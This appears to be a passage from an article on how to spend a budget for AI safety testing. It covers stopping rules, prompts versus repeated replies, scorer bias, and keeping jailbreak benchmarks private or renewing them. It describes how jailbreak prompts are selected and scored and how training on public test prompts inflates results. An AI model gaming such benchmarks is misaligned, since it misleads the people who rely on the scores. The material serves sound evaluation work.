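A tester can also save money by stopping early. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* introduces optstop, a program that stops sampling a question, or a whole group of questions, once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The program needs no calibration. The paper reports savings of 57% to 97% in an evaluation that planned ten runs of each of 200 questions, with the same overall conclusions as the full run.

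Those reductions depend on how many runs the original plan included. Running each of the 200 questions once would already have cut the runs by 90%. A 97% cut leaves about 60 runs, so at least 140 questions were never asked. That is fine for estimating an average but bad for finding failures. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which describes the same program, acknowledges that the reduction would be smaller for leaner plans. It also describes a safeguard that requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a rare success may be what the test is meant to find. A safety test with few unsafe replies would often trigger this safeguard.

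When to stop testing should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, also takes this approach. If the purpose is to rank models, testing can stop once the differences that matter between them are clear, even if each model's failure rate is still uncertain.

### New prompts or more replies?

Suppose a tester draws n independent prompts and collects k replies to each. The variance of the measured failure rate is

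σ²_between/n + σ²_within/(nk).

Here σ²_between is the variance across prompts in the chance of an unsafe reply, and σ²_within is the average variance between replies to the same prompt. More replies per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

If new prompts use none of the budget and the tester can collect T replies in total, then n = T/k and the variance becomes (kσ²_between + σ²_within)/T. This is lowest at k = 1, so the tester should use as many prompts as possible and send each one once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic and notes the same assumption about new prompts.

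Now let each new prompt cost c_p to write and vet, and each reply c_r to generate and score. A budget B buys n = B/(c_p + kc_r) prompts. Substituting this into the variance gives

(σ²_between + σ²_within/k)(c_p + kc_r)/B.

As k rises, one part of this product grows in proportion to k and another shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

k = √[(c_p/c_r) × (σ²_within/σ²_between)].

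Suppose a prompt costs $5, a reply costs $0.05 and the budget is $2,000. The unsafe rate is 10%, so the total variance is 0.09. Four fifths of that variance is between prompts. The best number of replies per prompt, k, is √(100 × ¼), or 5.

| Replies per prompt | Prompts affordable | Total replies | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 396 | 396 | 2.95 |
| 2 | 392 | 784 | 2.82 |
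| 5 | 380 | 1,900 | 2.76 |
| 20 | 333 | 6,660 | 2.90 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 3.72 |

Using the best number of replies per prompt is only slightly better than using one, even though a prompt takes up a hundred times as much of the budget as a reply. A tester who doesn't know the variances can safely use two or three replies per prompt.

Repeated replies are more useful when each prompt takes a great deal of work to make. Experts have to build each of AISI's simulated networks, so ten runs on one network are easier to justify than ten replies to a one-line request. Repeated replies are also more useful when a claim covers only a fixed list of prompts, because the between-prompt term then drops out of the margin of error. In the example, going from one reply to five on the same 380 prompts cuts the margin from 1.3 points to 0.6.

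Tests with the same average score can differ in how much replies to the same question vary. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. Results on individual questions were more consistent for word problems about tables than for questions on logical fallacies, but the table questions differed more from one another. Collecting more replies per question would therefore help more with the fallacy set, while adding questions would help more with the table set.

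On harmful requests, model responses appear to vary more between prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times.

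Ranking models can justify collecting more replies per prompt. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes much of the variance between prompts, but not the variation between replies to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation between replies was usually the larger part of the noise in such comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest gap between two models that could be reliably detected was about 8 points with one answer per question. Averaging many answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

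On a mathematics test, Wang's figures imply that the within-question variance of the difference was at least four times the between-question variance. With that ratio and the prices above, the best k for comparing two models would be about 14, since each extra reply now costs $0.10 for the pair. If 100 models share the prompts, the cost of writing each prompt is divided among them, and the best k falls to 2. Wang studied mostly mathematics and coding, and Larsen's results suggest that safety labels vary less between replies.

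*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible than spreading the same total number of responses over more items. This appears to contradict the rule of one reply per prompt, but the paper's simulations covered several metrics, and the formula above applies only to a plain average.

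Some repeats are also useful for checking how precise a result is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, considered running 880 coding tasks five times each, with a budget for only 1,100 runs. If every task always gives the same result, one run of each gives the exact score, but the tester can't know that without repeats. They ran every task once and repeated a random 220. Where few repeats disagreed with the first run, they could justify a narrower confidence interval. Their interval was narrower on average than the one from 1,100 randomly chosen runs in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

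A tester can also repeat some prompts more than others. Jo and Wilson propose sending each prompt a few times, then dividing the remaining replies in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's results. This is efficient for estimating an average over a fixed list, but it can miss rare failures. Suppose a prompt draws an unsafe reply 5% of the time and the first round collects five replies. There is a 77% chance that all five are safe, in which case the estimated standard deviation is zero and the prompt gets no further replies.

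Adaptive methods can similarly leave prompts untried. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested a method that picks each prompt based on earlier results. On JailbreakBench, it had tried only 26% of the prompts after collecting as many replies as there were prompts, and 51% after collecting twice as many. A tester looking for failures should run every prompt at least once before letting such a method choose which to repeat.

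### Paying for better scoring

Neither new prompts nor repeated replies reduce an error that the scorer makes throughout the test. If different reasonable scorers would give failure rates with a variance of σ²_scorer, and the tester averages J of them, the variance becomes

σ²_between/n + σ²_within/(nk) + σ²_scorer/J.

In the $2,000 example, the best design has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the scorers' rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the total standard error with one scorer is 5.2 points. Doubling the number of prompts reduces it only to 5.1, while averaging three scorers reduces it to 3.2.

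Messing measured this on 141 replies to AILuminate prompts. Differences between the three language models used as scorers accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average. Another 29% came from differences in how the scorers rated particular replies or responded to the wording of their instructions. Using three scorers with three wordings each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one scorer with one wording. A design costing 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%, mostly because the extra money went to repeating the same scoring calls.

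On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no such scorer, differences between questions were the largest source of error instead. A plan that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that first spent its budget on new questions. Testers should therefore run a small pilot to find the largest source of error before deciding how to spend the budget.

If a scorer gives varying labels to the same reply, the tester can concentrate repeated calls where they help most. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) send more calls to the replies whose scores vary most, which reduced the worst error on two datasets compared with an equal split. But if a scorer is consistently wrong about a reply, its scores don't vary, so that reply gets no extra calls. Several scorers can also share a bias, which averaging their scores won't remove.

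A small set of human labels can correct the bias in a scorer's unsafe rate. Suppose a scorer labels 2,000 independent replies and people label a random 200 of them. The tester takes the scorer's unsafe rate and adds the average difference between the human and scorer labels on those 200. If the unsafe rate is 10% and people and the scorer disagree on 2% of replies, equally in both directions, the standard error is about 1.2 points. With human labels alone, the standard error would be 2.1 points for 200 labels, and reaching 1.2 would take about 620. If the disagreement is 10%, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the tester would do better to use only the human labels. Improving a poor scorer can therefore increase precision as much as adding hundreds of human labels.

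Agent tests have a similar problem with scaffolds, the software around the model, because a model may do well with one and badly with another. Hardy and colleagues estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably each of nine benchmarks ranks the underlying models. On one web-browsing benchmark, reliability was 0.148, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Reaching about 0.71 would take only 14 tasks per benchmark, at a cost of $8,144.

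A buyer who will deploy one model with one scaffold doesn't need this breadth. Hardy and colleagues found that each benchmark ranked such fixed combinations with a reliability of at least 0.935. These benchmarks measure ability, so the figures may differ for safety benchmarks.

### Exposure and renewal

Short tests are easier to game. If a developer trains a model on a public 50-prompt subset of a 1,000-prompt benchmark and fixes only the failures on those prompts, the failure rate falls to zero on the subset but by at most five percentage points on the full benchmark.

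An adaptive test draws on a larger pool, but it exposes some prompts much more than others. A program that starts every test by assuming the model has average ability sends every model the same first prompt and keeps choosing the most informative prompts after that. Choosing at random among the ten best candidates would spread the exposure, with some loss of precision. Adaptive tests also make results harder to dispute or check, because two developers will see different prompts.

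Prompts lose value even if nobody deliberately trains on them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, so the test can no longer measure how much more capable a later model is. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company commentary, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws disclosed in the previous three months. The older flaws may have appeared in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder, but the two scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

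One response is to keep some prompts private. MLCommons, the industry group behind AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts per language and divides them between a public practice set and a private official set. For its jailbreak benchmark, it also withholds the attack prompts and code but lets authorized auditors and trusted researchers review the evidence. A model that does much better on public prompts than on comparable private ones has probably learned the public ones.

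A tester who sends hidden prompts to a developer's servers reveals them to that developer. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program, launched in 2026, avoids this by running submitted models on blind data in an isolated environment. Its first three tasks are in image analysis, so it doesn't yet show how well the arrangement works for red teaming. NIST says organizations that contribute data also get measurements of leading models without building the infrastructure themselves. However, outsiders can't check a hidden pool for duplicates or faulty prompts.

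Another response is to make the collection easy to replace. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generate a large pool of candidate prompts from 200 HarmBench requests. They run the prompts on four small open "development models" and use the results to select a benchmark. To renew it, they rerun the process with new development models or a different random seed. The table shows how three selection rules performed on ten other models, which form 45 pairs. A pair counts as separated if the two models' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

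| Selection rule | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models separated | Requests that drew an unsafe reply, average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 66.7% |
| Most successful prompts overall | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 66.9% |
| Most successful prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 85.4% |

Choosing the most successful prompts overall gave the highest attack success rate but separated the fewest pairs of models. It was also a poor way to find different failures, because many of the chosen prompts repeated the same vulnerable requests. Taking requests in turn exposed far more vulnerable requests and separated six more pairs of models. None of the three attack success rates estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use, since even the random rule draws from prompts built to succeed as attacks.

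A renewed benchmark is a different test, so a lower failure rate on it doesn't prove that models have improved. The tester needs to run some older models on the new prompts to make results from the two versions comparable. With five older models and 200 new prompts, that adds 1,000 replies to each renewal.

Old prompts are still useful for checking that past weaknesses haven't returned. For this reason, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. Passing such a test shows only that the model resists those particular prompts.

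### Matching the budget to the purpose

| Decision | Estimating a failure rate | Ranking models | Finding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts? | A random sample of the requests the claim covers | The same random sample for every model, or a short calibrated test if a matrix already exists | Many different requests, then rewordings of the most dangerous |
| Pay for calibration? | No | Only if hundreds of models or more will take the test | No |
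| Replies per prompt | One to three, or more if prompts are very expensive | More if the models are close and new prompts are scarce | At least one for every prompt, and many for the most dangerous |
| Scoring | Human labels on a random sample of replies | One scorer for all models, with a second to see whether the order changes | Human review of flagged replies and some apparently safe ones |
| When to stop | The margin of error is small enough for the decision | The gaps that matter are clear | New types of failure have become rare enough, or the money runs out |
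| Old prompts | Replace them once developers may have trained on them | Keep some to connect old and new versions | Keep them to check that fixes still work |

A tester with more than one purpose should run the random sample first and report its failure rate separately. The failures it finds can then guide a targeted search. Suppose 300 random prompts give a failure rate of 2% and 200 targeted prompts give 20%. The pooled rate of 9.2% estimates neither ordinary risk nor the success of a determined attacker, and it would change if the tester divided the same budget differently.
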